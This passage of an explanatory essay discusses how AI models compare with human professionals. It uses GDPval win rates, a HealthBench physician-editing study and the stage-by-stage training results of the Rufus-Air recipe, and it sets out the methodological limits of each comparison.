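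Professionals doing their own kind of work are much harder to beat than Reddit users. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on such work with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). A task might require a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's on the same task, without knowing which is which.

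In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. Most of the figures OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 were higher.

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |

These scores count a tie as a success, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100%, and a score of 50% does not mean parity. GPT-5.5's wins must outnumber its losses unless about 70% or more of its comparisons were ties. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that threshold is only about 35%.

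GPT-5.5 has therefore very probably cleared the matched bar against professionals, on tasks with a clear brief and a finished product. The judges were experts, and blinding limited any prejudice for or against AI. The comparison does not show whether the model would beat the best professional in each field, because its output on each task is compared with only one person's attempt. It also leaves out the parts of a job that do not produce a document, such as finding out what a client really wants.

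Stronger models have come out since April, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can now do. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) finds that larger gains on GDPval are correlated with faster growth in businesses' use of frontier models, though many other things could cause both.

In OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench study, physicians wrote responses to conversations about health, and a language model graded the responses against criteria that physicians had written. Some of the physicians could start from responses by AI models. They improved on responses by models from September 2024, but their changes to responses by models from April 2025 did not raise the score.

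This is a harder test for a model than an ordinary win rate. A physician who receives a good response can keep it and correct its mistakes, so failing to improve it suggests the response is already close to what the physician could achieve with help. But the result depends on the grading criteria. If a physician removes a misleading sentence or makes the advice easier to follow, the score won't rise unless a criterion covers the change. Most physicians also don't practise writing long replies for a chatbot.

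More recent scores are harder to relate to human ability. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports a length-adjusted score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional for the model, which was released in September 2026. The page's table compares this score only with those of other AI models, which range from 52.1% to 60.9%. Without a physician's score on the same scale, the table shows progress between models but not how they compare with doctors.

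### Why beating professionals does not isolate the cause

In the summarisation study, the model outperformed the people who had written its demonstrations. The professionals in GDPval serve only as a comparison, so a model could beat them by imitating better professionals or by combining the knowledge of many specialists, without surpassing its own training examples.

Current training pipelines also mix so many methods that it is hard to tell from a final score how much any one of them contributed. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open eight-stage recipe from Amazon. It starts with SFT on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses written by other language models. The next six stages use reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. The last stage is called RLHF, but its reward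 comes from a judge model, and the developers commissioned no new human annotation for any part of the recipe.

The model's scores after each training stage partly separate the effects of SFT from those of later training. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the model scored 90.8% after SFT and 88.3% after the final stage, so the later stages did not improve its result. On graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 68.2% after SFT to 75.6% after the final stage. Reinforcement learning on instruction following raised its score on a test of long conversations from 31.1% to 55.8%.

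The RLHF stage helped most where no program can check the answer. On Arena-Hard, which measures a model's win rate against a baseline model, it raised Rufus-Air's score from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The official release, which another team trained from the same base model, still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. Chang and colleagues describe SFT as the stage that builds broad abilities and reinforcement learning as the stage that refines them.

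The RLHF gains in *Rufus-Air* are evidence that optimising a preference reward improves open-ended writing, but they were measured against another model. GDPval compares models with human professionals, but its published scores are for fully trained models. Measuring how much reward optimisation helps a model outperform professionals would require comparing the same model, before and after that stage, with the same professionals' work.
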